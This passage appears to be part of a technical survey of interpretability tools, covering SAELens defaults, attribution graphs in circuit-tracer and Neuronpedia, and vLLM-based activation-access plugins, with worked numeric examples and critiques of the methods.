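The catalogue also makes some SAEs much easier to find than others. Google trained several SAEs for each layer and size, and the catalogue labels one of them "canonical". SAELens' documentation uses `layer_12/width_16k/canonical` in nearly every example. Chanin's test of random seeds used a larger canonical SAE from layer 12, and Karvonen and colleagues trained their Gemma SAEs on that layer too. Layer 12 is a sensible choice because it is near the middle of the model, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that SAEs may behave differently in other layers.

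### Copied settings

The SAELens developers warn that their defaults "may not be optimal for real SAEs" because best practice is changing quickly. They advise users to open the `cfg.json` of an SAE on Hugging Face and "just copy its values as a starting point". That file doesn't record any reasons for the values, so a user who copies them can't easily find a justification for them.

Copied values may also not suit the new model. Suppose the activations in the new layer are twice as large. If the feature values double as well, the squared error becomes four times as large, but the sparsity penalty only doubles. The same λ then has half the influence it had before, and the SAE will probably have more active features. SAELens can rescale activations to a standard size first, which largely solves this problem if the user copies that setting too.

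The documentation also labels the basic design and two later ones, TopK and Gated, "legacy", and labels BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka "SOTA" (state of the art). These labels probably influence newcomers more than any benchmark does, but the page gives little evidence for them. It supports JumpReLU by mentioning that Anthropic and Gemma Scope use it. Karvonen and colleagues found that the basic design did worse than the others on five of eight measures, which supports its label, but they found it hard to tell TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU apart on most of SAEBench.

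A user who copies code from the page may not follow its labels. The first full example and the configuration file that the developers suggest as a template both train an SAE of the basic, legacy design. The configuration file comes from an SAE that Bloom trained on Gemma 2B.

Some settings have better support from research. BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number of features active, 100 by default. The documentation doesn't explain this default, but it is within the range of 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend as a compromise between their measures.

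Since version 6, SAELens has always multiplied each feature's sparsity penalty by the length of its decoder direction, which used to be optional. According to SAELens' migration guide, "this is always the right thing to do", but the guide doesn't explain why. Without the multiplication, an SAE could halve the penalty by halving every feature value and doubling the length of every direction, without changing the approximation or making the features any sparser.

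According to the same guide, version 6 raised JumpReLU's default bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05. The bandwidth controls how close a feature's value must be to its threshold for training to adjust the threshold. The stated aim was to make these SAEs respond faster during training. The documentation's two detailed JumpReLU examples use bandwidths of 2.0 and 0.01, for different versions of the sparsity penalty. Someone who copies the first example therefore gets a bandwidth 40 times the version 6 default.

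Copied code can also outlast the version it was written for. Before version 6, the loader returned three objects, but now it returns only the SAE. The Hugging Face pages for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* and dams2005's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* still show the old form, with identical comments, although both were released after version 6. The old code still works but produces a warning.

### Centred activations

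The training documentation says it is "often best" to turn off TransformerLens' default centring of the weights that write to the residual stream. SAELens' *Usage Guide* recommends turning off all the default weight changes when using an SAE, because they "may break your SAE".

An SAE reads the residual stream directly, without the LayerNorm that makes centring harmless to the model's own layers. If a feature has encoder weights *e* and bias *b*, and the activation *x* has mean *m*, the feature's value before ReLU changes from

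*e* · *x* + *b* to *e* · *x* + *b* − *m* × (sum of the weights in *e*).

The vector (2, 4, 9) has a mean of 5, so centring it gives (−3, −1, 4). A feature with weights (1, 0, 1) and a bias of −8 has the value 2 + 9 − 8 = 3 on the raw vector. On the centred vector the sum is −3 + 4 − 8 = −7, which ReLU sets to zero. A feature with weights (−1, 0, 1) has the same value on both vectors, because its weights sum to zero.

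The error arises only when activations enter the SAE. If the user puts the SAE's approximation back into the model, the next LayerNorm removes any extra mean. Centring changes the output of an MLP, which is the tutorial's hook point, but it wouldn't affect an SAE trained on the MLP's neurons. The guide's example uses Gemma 2, but the warning matters more for models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, because Gemma 2 uses RMSNorm, for which centring isn't safe anyway.

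The reverse mismatch occurs when an SAE trained on centred activations receives uncentred ones from Hugging Face, nnsight or TransformerBridge. Neither mismatch produces an error message, because the vector has the expected length. Users can check for both by looking in the configuration for the options used to load the model, or by comparing L0 and the loss with the published figures.

The *Usage Guide* describes TransformerLens 3 as a beta, so the developers were already giving this advice before the April 2026 release made raw weights the default. The advice shows that some users had a reason to reject the old default, namely that most existing SAEs were trained on raw activations. The guide doesn't claim that raw activations give better features, and the same reasoning would favour centring if most SAEs had been trained on centred activations.

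### Looser ties to TransformerLens

SAELens 6.0.0 came out on 14 July 2025, according to piwheels' *sae-lens* page. The developers made the new version partly to separate SAE training from the code for running language models, so that researchers could train SAEs on other networks, such as vision models. They also removed about a dozen options that they thought confused new users.

TransformerLens remains the recommended way to run a language model with SAELens, but users can now load a Hugging Face model instead if they use Hugging Face's module names. In GPT-2, for example, `blocks.1.hook_resid_post` becomes `transformer.h.1`. A saved SAE can include both names. SAELens also has a class built on TransformerBridge for models that `HookedTransformer` doesn't support, such as Gemma 3. When both classes support a model, the developers still prefer `HookedTransformer` because it is more mature.

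nnsight has gained ground too. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, reported that Neuronpedia, which belongs to the same organisation as SAELens, was using it for several models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

Because SAELens supports several tools, it also takes on the problems of each. The *Usage Guide*'s plain PyTorch example checks whether a layer has returned a tuple or a tensor before passing the activation to the SAE, but its nnsight example always takes `output[0]`, the practice that caused silent errors when Hugging Face changed what its layers return.

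## Attribution graphs in circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features in a model influence each other and the output on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges are estimates of how much each node influenced the others and the output. For example, a graph can show a "Dallas" feature leading to a "Texas" feature a few layers later, which then leads the model to answer "Austin". A sparse autoencoder alone lists only the features that are active at one point in the model, without the connections between them.

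Anthropic published the attribution graph method in March 2025. Anyone can now make a graph by typing a sentence into the website Neuronpedia, which runs the circuit-tracer library. Unlike activation patching, the method doesn't require the user to choose a metric, an ablation or a second prompt. It involves other choices instead, most of which have defaults.

### Transcoders

MLPs make it hard to trace one feature's effect on another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can stand in for the MLP, which avoids tracing effects through the neurons.

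A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates one MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's method, prefer a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If *a*(*k*) is the list of feature values at layer *k*, the predicted MLP output at layer *n* is

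*ŷ*(*n*) = *D*(1→*n*) *a*(1) + *D*(2→*n*) *a*(2) + … + *D*(*n*→*n*) *a*(*n*),

where *D*(*k*→*n*) is the decoder from layer *k* to layer *n*.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) produce shorter graphs than per-layer transcoders (PLTs), because models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. But if the original model works in seven steps, the shorter graph hides them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and accept it to make the graphs more readable.

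### A substitute model for one prompt

Errors build up when transcoders replace all of a model's MLPs. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features. When it replaced the MLPs, the model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%.

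To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a more exact substitute:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's features.
3. At each layer and token position, add an error term, equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction.
4. Fix the attention weights, and the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide, at their values from the original run.

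The substitute now has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. This is not evidence that the features are right, because a transcoder that always predicted zero would match just as well. The error terms would then contain the MLPs' entire output.

Fixing the attention and normalisation makes each feature's input a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The only remaining nonlinearity is the feature's own activation function.

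### Calculating an edge

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s*→*t*), with *w*(*s*→*t*) = Σ *d*ₛ(*n*)ᵀ *J*(*n*→*t*) *e*ₜ.

Here *a*ₛ is the source's value, *d*ₛ(*n*) is the direction it writes at layer *n*, and *e*ₜ is the direction the target reads. The matrix *J*(*n*→*t*) adds up all the routes from layer *n* to the target through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The sum over *n* covers every layer that the source writes to before the target reads. For a token or an error term, the node's own vector replaces *a*ₛ*d*ₛ.

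An invented example has three nodes: the token "Dallas", a "Texas" feature at the same position, and the output "Austin". The residual stream has two dimensions. The token's vector is (2, 1). The Texas feature reads the direction (1, 1) and writes (0, 2) for each unit of its value. An attention head puts half of its attention on "Dallas" and copies the residual stream from there to the last position, where "Austin" reads the direction (1, 2). For simplicity, normalisation divides by 1.

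| Edge | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | (2, 1) · (1, 1) | 3 |
| Texas → Austin | 3 × 0.5 × (0, 2) · (1, 2) | 6 |
| Dallas → Austin | 0.5 × (2, 1) · (1, 2) | 2 |

These nodes add 8 to the logit for "Austin", and 6 of that comes through the Texas feature. The graph therefore predicts that removing this feature would lower the logit by 6. It does not show why the head placed half of its attention on "Dallas".

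### Scores and pruning thresholds

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the code ranks nodes by their influence on the output. It takes the absolute value of every edge and divides each target's incoming edges by their total. If *A* now stands for the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

Suppose an error term also adds 2 to "Austin". The edges into "Austin" are then 6 from Texas, 2 from "Dallas" and 2 from the error term, and dividing each by their total gives shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. "Dallas" has an influence of 0.8, which is its direct share of 0.2 plus 0.6 through Texas. The error term has an influence of 0.2.

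The replacement score is the proportion of influence that starts from the prompt's tokens instead of from error terms, which is 0.8 here. The completeness score is the share of each node's immediate input that doesn't come from error terms, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence. "Austin" has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 1, and Texas has a share of 1 and a weight of 0.6, so completeness is (0.8 + 0.6)/1.6 = 0.875.

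The replacement score falls further below the completeness score on longer paths. If a path has five steps and every node on it gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The CLT's shorter paths probably account for much of its advantage. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness of 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for PLTs, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

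Both scores describe the substitute model, and neither requires an experiment on the original model. Because the scores use absolute values, an error term that works against the answer counts the same as one that supports it.

Pruning then removes the weaker nodes and edges. By default, the code keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds "arbitrary" and say they chose them by hand, to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to read. For one prompt about an acronym, they give these results:

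| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score of a pruned graph counts the removed nodes as errors, so it depends on how much the user chose to prune as well as on the quality of the transcoder.

The open library *circuit-tracer* keeps the same defaults. Its package page lists a node threshold of 0.8 and an edge threshold of 0.98 for the command-line tool, although the example code in the library's paper sets the edge threshold to 0.95.

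### An open version of the method

Anthropic's first case studies were mostly about Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights it has not released, so other researchers could look at the graphs but couldn't make their own. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski then wrote an open library in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors.

Earlier code for finding circuits of features needed a set of prompts and a metric. The *circuit-tracer* library needs only one prompt, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025). It traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95% of the probability.

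With this default, a graph for the "Mary" logit on the IOI prompt would include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Users who want to know why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" have to request a trace of the logit difference instead.

circuit-tracer normally runs on TransformerLens's `HookedTransformer`, the class that TransformerLens plans to drop in its next major version. It can also use nnsight, which supports more models but is slower. EleutherAI, a research group, wrote a separate library called Attribute, and Goodfire built its own version for internal use. Most users probably met the method on Neuronpedia, though, where nobody has to install anything. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, counted almost 5,000 user-made graphs by mid-June 2025. By August there were more than 7,000.

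### Files, groups and links

Neuronpedia stores each graph as a JSON file. Lin based the required fields on Anthropic's original files and provided a validator that lists errors and missing fields. Researchers can upload a graph from any software that produces this format. Early examples included a GPT-2 small graph from Goodfire and one from EleutherAI for a four-layer model. The validator can confirm that a website can display a file, but it doesn't check whether the edges were calculated correctly.

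circuit-tracer can also save the raw graph, and it prunes when it writes the files for display. In the viewer, readers can hide more nodes but can't bring back the ones that pruning removed. Anyone who wants to check the effect of a looser threshold needs the raw graph or has to run the attribution again.

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features into "supernodes" by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues combined three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, since the diagrams leave out dull but necessary features such as "this is a math problem".

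Neuronpedia saves these decisions in the graph's web address, which papers can cite. Hanna and colleagues do this for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their link selects 26 nodes, puts six features in a group called "Texas", and sets the pruning threshold to 0.6. The link for their other example, a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, uses 0.7. Both thresholds hide more of the graph than the default of 0.8.

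The Dallas link doesn't quite match the paper. Hanna and colleagues report using a CLT with 2.5 million features, or about 96,000 for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Every feature number in the link is below 16,384, the width of Google's per-layer transcoders for that model. Feature 5943 in layer 21 is in a group named "capital cities / say a capital city", and Lin gives the label "cities" for the feature with that number in Google's set. So the linked graph probably shows PLT features rather than CLT features. The paper's chart of the follow-up experiment also uses a reworded prompt. This doesn't undermine the experiment, but readers who follow the link are probably not looking at the features that the researchers changed.

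### Machine-written labels

Each feature has a page on Neuronpedia with the texts that activate it most, the tokens it promotes and a short description, usually written by a language model. The older labelling method, which showed the language model the texts that activated a feature, often failed on features that serve to predict the next token. Lin gives the example of feature 14110 in layer 20, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet described as "citation numbers". The token after its strongest activation was always "8", and a new method that also uses the following token labelled it "say 8".

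In June 2025, Neuronpedia made the new labels the default for layers 16 to 25 of Google's Gemma transcoders. A reader who opened the same graph before and after the change could see different descriptions of the same features. Lin acknowledges that the new method may miss subtle patterns over longer texts, because it often works from lists of tokens without their context, though no example had turned up.

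People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had often done this with addition features when they relied on example texts alone. They thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Labels for addition features are unusually easy to check, because researchers can run every two-digit sum and see exactly when a feature is active. They can't check a label such as "harmful request" as thoroughly.

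### Five organisations compare notes

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, which runs Neuronpedia, published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). It reports that attribution graphs of small open models had reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. In Gemma 2 2B, the Dallas prompt activated Texas features and then features for saying "Austin", and the graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

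Goodfire and EleutherAI wrote their own code, so their results are better evidence than results from several groups running circuit-tracer would be. But they used the same kind of graph, so any fault in the method would affect their results too.

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to a task that earlier researchers had studied in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. The graphs contained features that promote larger numbers, but also one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't seem to help with this task. Lindsey and colleagues note that these findings differ somewhat from the earlier ones, with many features responding only to a narrow range of years. They think this probably reflects how sparse transcoders learn.

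Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that four of the teams also compared eleven transcoder designs. CLTs generally did better than PLTs with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. The choice of activation function mattered little. The best results came from training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the extra ones.

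The teams measured success by the replacement score, and this influenced which methods they pursued. In one test, they trained a set of transcoders further so that the substitute's predictions, without error terms, would better match the original model's. The gap between the two sets of predictions (KL divergence) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, and they dropped the idea. Someone who wanted a substitute that works without error terms could reasonably have kept it. Ameisen and colleagues, who introduced the score in March, had described it as a useful guide rather than something fundamental to optimise.

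The score also depends on conventions for handling the prompt. GPT-2's residual stream is unusually large at the first token, which distorted the results. The teams therefore put an extra marker before each prompt and excluded it from the attribution. Scores computed without that marker may not be comparable.

Lindsey and colleagues' most serious doubt concerns addition. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task show something more like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not shape. They also compare a graph to an execution trace, since it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers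 in general.

### Attention features and outside tools

Attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that it attended to that token because "Aunt" came just before it. They acknowledge finding many cases in which this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless". The IOI task would probably be another, because a graph with fixed attention can't include the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name-mover heads.

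OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaces the attention layers as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, a layer of many small attention heads that learns to predict the original layer's output, much as a transcoder does for an MLP. Groups of Lorsa heads share the weights that determine where they attend, which keeps the layer small. But the heads in some groups have no clear connection in meaning, so their shared attention pattern may be hard to interpret.

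Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The new nodes are triangles, and selecting one shows the features that contributed most to its attention, including pairs with one feature at each end. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) illustrates them with a new version of the Dallas graph. In the three-node example, such a node might explain why the head attended to "Dallas". The method needs a second substitute, which adds its own errors. Anthropic's researchers also tried replacing attention layers. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, they describe the results as somewhat messy, probably because of poor training, and say they had no clear measure for comparing versions.

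According to the same April 2026 announcement, Hanna and Zheng Zhao added support for Top-K transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, so that circuit-tracer could load a set of them from Meta. The five organisations had already found Top-K about as good as the alternatives, so the main benefit was compatibility.

Other people have written tools that start from a finished graph. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a tool that requests a graph through Neuronpedia, keeps the nodes above an influence threshold, and runs related prompts to find out what each feature responds to. This could replace some manual labelling.

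Michael J. Kenney's circuit-motifs, which can load any graph in Neuronpedia's format, uses a technique from systems biology that counts small patterns of connections and compares the totals with those in randomly rewired networks. One such pattern is the feedforward loop, in which one node influences another both directly and through a third, as "Dallas" influences "Austin" in the three-node example. In *applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, Kenney analysed 99 graphs of 24 to 433 nodes. Feedforward loops were more common than chance in every graph, by an average of 25.7 standard deviations.

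Kenney's random networks had the same number of connections at each node and the same order of layers, so neither property explains the result. But the file combines the language model's structure with the effects of the transcoder and the pruning. The residual stream allows direct edges between distant layers, and pruning favours nodes with many strong paths to the output, so either could produce extra loops. Repeating the count at several pruning thresholds, and on a model with random weights, would help to separate these explanations.

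### What interventions can confirm

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test on the original model. They change a feature's value, insert the result in place of the MLP's usual output, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Some of these predictions can hardly fail. If attention is fixed, one feature's direct effect on another can be calculated, and Ameisen and colleagues describe such edges as "nearly forced to be confirmed". In the three-node example, lowering the Texas feature must lower the "Austin" logit. Testing effects further along the graph is more informative, because if A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A must reduce B but might not reduce C.

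They tested this more widely by removing every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, which suggests the graph gets the relative importance of connections mostly right. The sizes of the effects are less reliable. When they made the same change in the substitute and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the squared error was about 40% of the effect's squared size. Both measures got worse over further layers.

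Hanna and colleagues ran a more specific test on the Dallas prompt. They multiplied the Texas features by −4, set features for California to ten times their value on a similar prompt about Oakland, and limited the change to layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

This is more convincing than making "Austin" less likely, which almost any damage to the model could do. Still, such strong California features might promote "Sacramento" by a route the model doesn't normally use, a problem Makelov and colleagues warned about with subspaces. Ameisen and colleagues also had to use negative multiples or unusually large values in many of their tests, and generally chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They think their features often capture only part of a mechanism, so a weaker change leaves the rest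 working. That is plausible, but it also means the tests mainly check the direction of an effect.

Lin describes a similar test on Neuronpedia, where users can now change features from within a graph. Suppressing the Texas group made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and suppressing the "capital" group made it answer "Texas". Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit but not proof. The Albany result supports the idea of separate steps because the model still named a state capital.

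circuit-tracer's default for interventions differs from the one its method's inventors recommend. After a change, the library recalculates the features in the affected layers, a procedure called iterative patching. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph, which holds the MLP outputs in the chosen layers fixed. They warn that recalculating can cause a cascade of errors and makes the change less precise. Hanna and colleagues chose the constrained version for their Dallas test, but a user who accepts the default gets the other one.

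Interventions on features can't test what the error terms contain. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a model may give an answer because something switched off its "can't answer" features.

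### Decode's role

Decode runs SAELens and Neuronpedia, and it now seems to host circuit-tracer's code too. The 2025 circuit-tracer paper linked to a different group's repository, but the current citation on the package page points to Decode's. A researcher can therefore load an SAE, read its labels, generate a graph and publish a link to it with tools from one organisation. If a label or a file-format field is wrong, the tools that take their data from Neuronpedia will repeat the mistake.

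Decode has made it fairly easy to stop relying on the hosted Neuronpedia site. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code and more than four terabytes of data, including over 50 million feature descriptions. Anyone can run a private copy or replace parts of it. The links in published papers are harder to replace, since they still lead to the original site.

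Open code can also make it harder to tell which version someone used. The circuit-tracer package on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, came from the repository of a user called Caerii, not from the Decode repository listed in the citation on its page. The name "circuit-tracer" alone in a paper could therefore refer to either.

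## Faster tools and AI agents as users

Most interpretability libraries run models through ordinary PyTorch code, either Hugging Face's or their own. This code is easy to change but slow, and by 2026 the largest open models had about a trillion parameters. Companies that serve models to the public instead use inference engines, programs designed to generate text quickly for many users at once. vLLM is one of the most popular. Interpretability tools built on vLLM give access to some activations with much less overhead than others. Some researchers also leave the coding to AI agents, whose instructions contain further methodological choices.

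### How inference engines batch requests

Engineers at Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, to train a sparse autoencoder. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken about a year. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how they modified SGLang, an engine similar to vLLM, to process 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines can process all 3 billion tokens in about six hours.

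Much of the speed comes from batching. GPUs must read the model's weights from memory to produce each new token, and one read can serve many requests. A fixed batch loses some of this advantage because it runs until its longest answer is finished. If three answers have 10 tokens each and a fourth has 100, the batch runs for 100 steps and produces only 130 of the 400 tokens it could have produced. With continuous batching, a waiting request starts as soon as an answer in the batch ends.

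Hooks are harder to write for an inference engine than for an ordinary library. The library arranges activations in a grid of prompts and positions, with padding to make the prompts equally long. The engine joins the tokens of all current requests into one list. For prompts of five, three and four tokens, the grid has 15 places, three of them padding, while the list has 12 rows, and the second prompt occupies rows 6 to 8. The next step may contain different requests, so a hook needs an up-to-date record of where each one starts. Without it, the hook could easily change the wrong prompt.

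### vLLM-Lens

Cooney's *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin in the UK AI Security Institute's code base, uses vLLM's own record of where each prompt in a batch begins and ends, so it can apply a steering vector to one prompt while only reading activations from another.

When the developers announced the vLLM-Lens plugin in April 2026, they reported a speed test on OPT-30B, an older Meta model. They generated 1,000 answers and saved the residual stream after one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM run without saving the residual stream.

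These figures also imply that TransformerLens took about 5.5 times as long as Hugging Face, so the engine explains only part of the largest gap. For the libraries that don't use vLLM, the developers started with a batch of 512 prompts and halved it until the run fitted in memory. A library that uses more memory would therefore have run with smaller batches, which may explain some of the difference. The developers don't say which version of TransformerLens they used, and version 3.0, which runs models differently, came out that month.

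The developers acknowledge that they had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same computer cluster, used each library's default settings, and didn't test nnsight's remote service. In a provisional test, a newer version of nnsight, still in development, matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four, so the gap with nnsight may not last.

A test by IBM found a similar speed advantage over Hugging Face. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) report that steering a small Microsoft model took 25.1 seconds with Hugging Face and about 2.7 seconds with IBM's own vLLM plugin. Someone patching a single prompt in GPT-2 small would probably gain much less, because one prompt can't fill a large batch.

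### Only the residual stream

vLLM-Lens can read and change only the residual stream. This is the easiest place to reach when an engine splits a model across several GPUs. Each GPU computes some of a layer's heads and neurons, and the GPUs then combine their results, so that all of them hold the same residual stream. A tool can copy it from any one of them. Goodfire chose this point for the same reason. Attention patterns are especially hard to get, because fast engines usually compute attention in small blocks and never store the full pattern.

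vLLM's built-in extraction feature is narrower still. According to Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, its purpose is to help train draft models, small models that guess the next few tokens for a large model to check. It saves the residual stream at chosen layers, but only for tokens in the prompt. Interpretability researchers can use it, but its designers chose what it saves for a different purpose.

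Ko and Chen surveyed more than 600 papers from six AI conferences and gave the built-in feature a "programmability" score of 12.23% and their own plugin 100%. Their slides don't define the score, which is presumably the share of the papers' methods that each tool can support. The comparison deserves some caution because Ko and Chen were scoring their own tool, but the built-in feature does lack attention heads and many other internal values.

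Access to the residual stream is enough for probes, steering, and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). A user could also repeat the residual-stream patch from the IOI example by adding the difference between the clean and corrupted vectors. But they couldn't find out which attention heads moved the information, because the plugin has no access to them.

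The developers built vLLM-Lens for what they call top-down interpretability, which means trying to find or alter information in a model without fully understanding how the model processes it. The restriction therefore follows from their interests, but it may also influence other people's. On 16 GPUs, the developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. Tracing a circuit in the same model would require new engine code, so a researcher with a deadline has a strong reason to use probes instead.

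If many people make that choice, the field will learn much more about what information the largest models contain than about how they use it. In the pyvene developers' study of gender in Pythia, for example, a probe could read gender almost everywhere, but changing it altered the pronoun in far fewer places. Nobody seems to have measured whether faster tools have shifted research in this way, and the effect would be hard to separate from a preference for probes that grew for other reasons.

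Users can add hooks by editing the source code, which Cooney's documentation describes as "easy enough for coding agents". But in the April announcement, the developers wrote that coding agents struggle to reason about vLLM's internals. Other plugins already reach more of the model, such as IBM's *vLLM Hook*, which can access attention patterns and heads.

### interp-engine

Neuronpedia released its own engine, interp-engine, on 31 August 2026. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard hook points that work on architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, including models with more than one residual stream. The engine runs on vLLM by default. In a demonstration on DeepSeek V4 Flash, it finished about seven times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers with the same output, and Lin reports more than 40 times the total throughput.

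The engine reduces the pressure to use residual-stream methods, but probably doesn't eliminate it. Users tell a planning tool which hook points they need before it suggests a GPU, so access to more points can still cost more. The website also has diagrams of where each point is in a model and how the engine derives it. These could help when one name refers to different quantities in different architectures, a problem that nnterp's checks can miss.

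In January, Neuronpedia was running several of its models on nnsight. By the end of August, it used interp-engine for all its production work. People who make graphs or steer models on the website didn't choose the new engine, so their use of it isn't evidence that they prefer it.

### What agreement between engines can test

Lin reports that Neuronpedia compared interp-engine's outputs with those of Hugging Face and other interpretability engines on more than 50 models. In the process, the team found incorrect outputs in other engines and helped fix them. The announcement doesn't name the engines or describe the errors, so readers can't tell whether any published results depended on those errors.

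University of Washington's *Ekka* (2026), a system that uses an AI agent to diagnose silent errors in inference engines, gives an example of how engines can differ. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. Hugging Face and vLLM both have a module called `RotaryEmbedding` for this, but Hugging Face's module calculates the cosine and sine of the angle, while vLLM's applies the rotation. For an angle of 90 degrees and a query of (3, 1), Hugging Face's module returns 0 and 1, and vLLM's returns (−1, 3). Both engines can still compute the same attention. A comparison that matches modules by name would report an error that doesn't exist, and a researcher who moved a hook from one engine to the other would read a different quantity.

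Even correct engines rarely produce identical outputs, because computers round after each operation and engines add numbers in different orders. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the large numbers cancel first. Comparisons therefore need a tolerance, which can hide small errors. When Hugging Face is the reference, an engine will also pass if it reproduces a mistake in Hugging Face's version of the model.

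Agreement within a small tolerance is good evidence that two programs carry out the same calculation, but it doesn't show that the calculation answers the researcher's question. For example, two engines could get identical results when they ablate a head with zeros, even if zero is a poor replacement value.

The Jacobian lens, which Lin used for the speed demonstration, shows the difference. It extends the logit lens, which applies a model's final layer to an activation from an earlier layer to see which tokens the model seems to predict at that point. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix that approximates the effect of the layers in between. If that matrix is the identity, which leaves the activation unchanged, the two methods should give the same result.

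*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes rewriting the method and running this check, which gave a difference of exactly zero. A second check compared the calculated derivatives with the effect of small changes to the network and found a relative error of at most 0.00000084. The replication still failed, and a coding error in the parts covered by these checks is unlikely to explain why. GPT-2 may be unsuitable for the method, or the original finding may not generalise, and greater numerical precision cannot show which.

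### Instructions for AI agents

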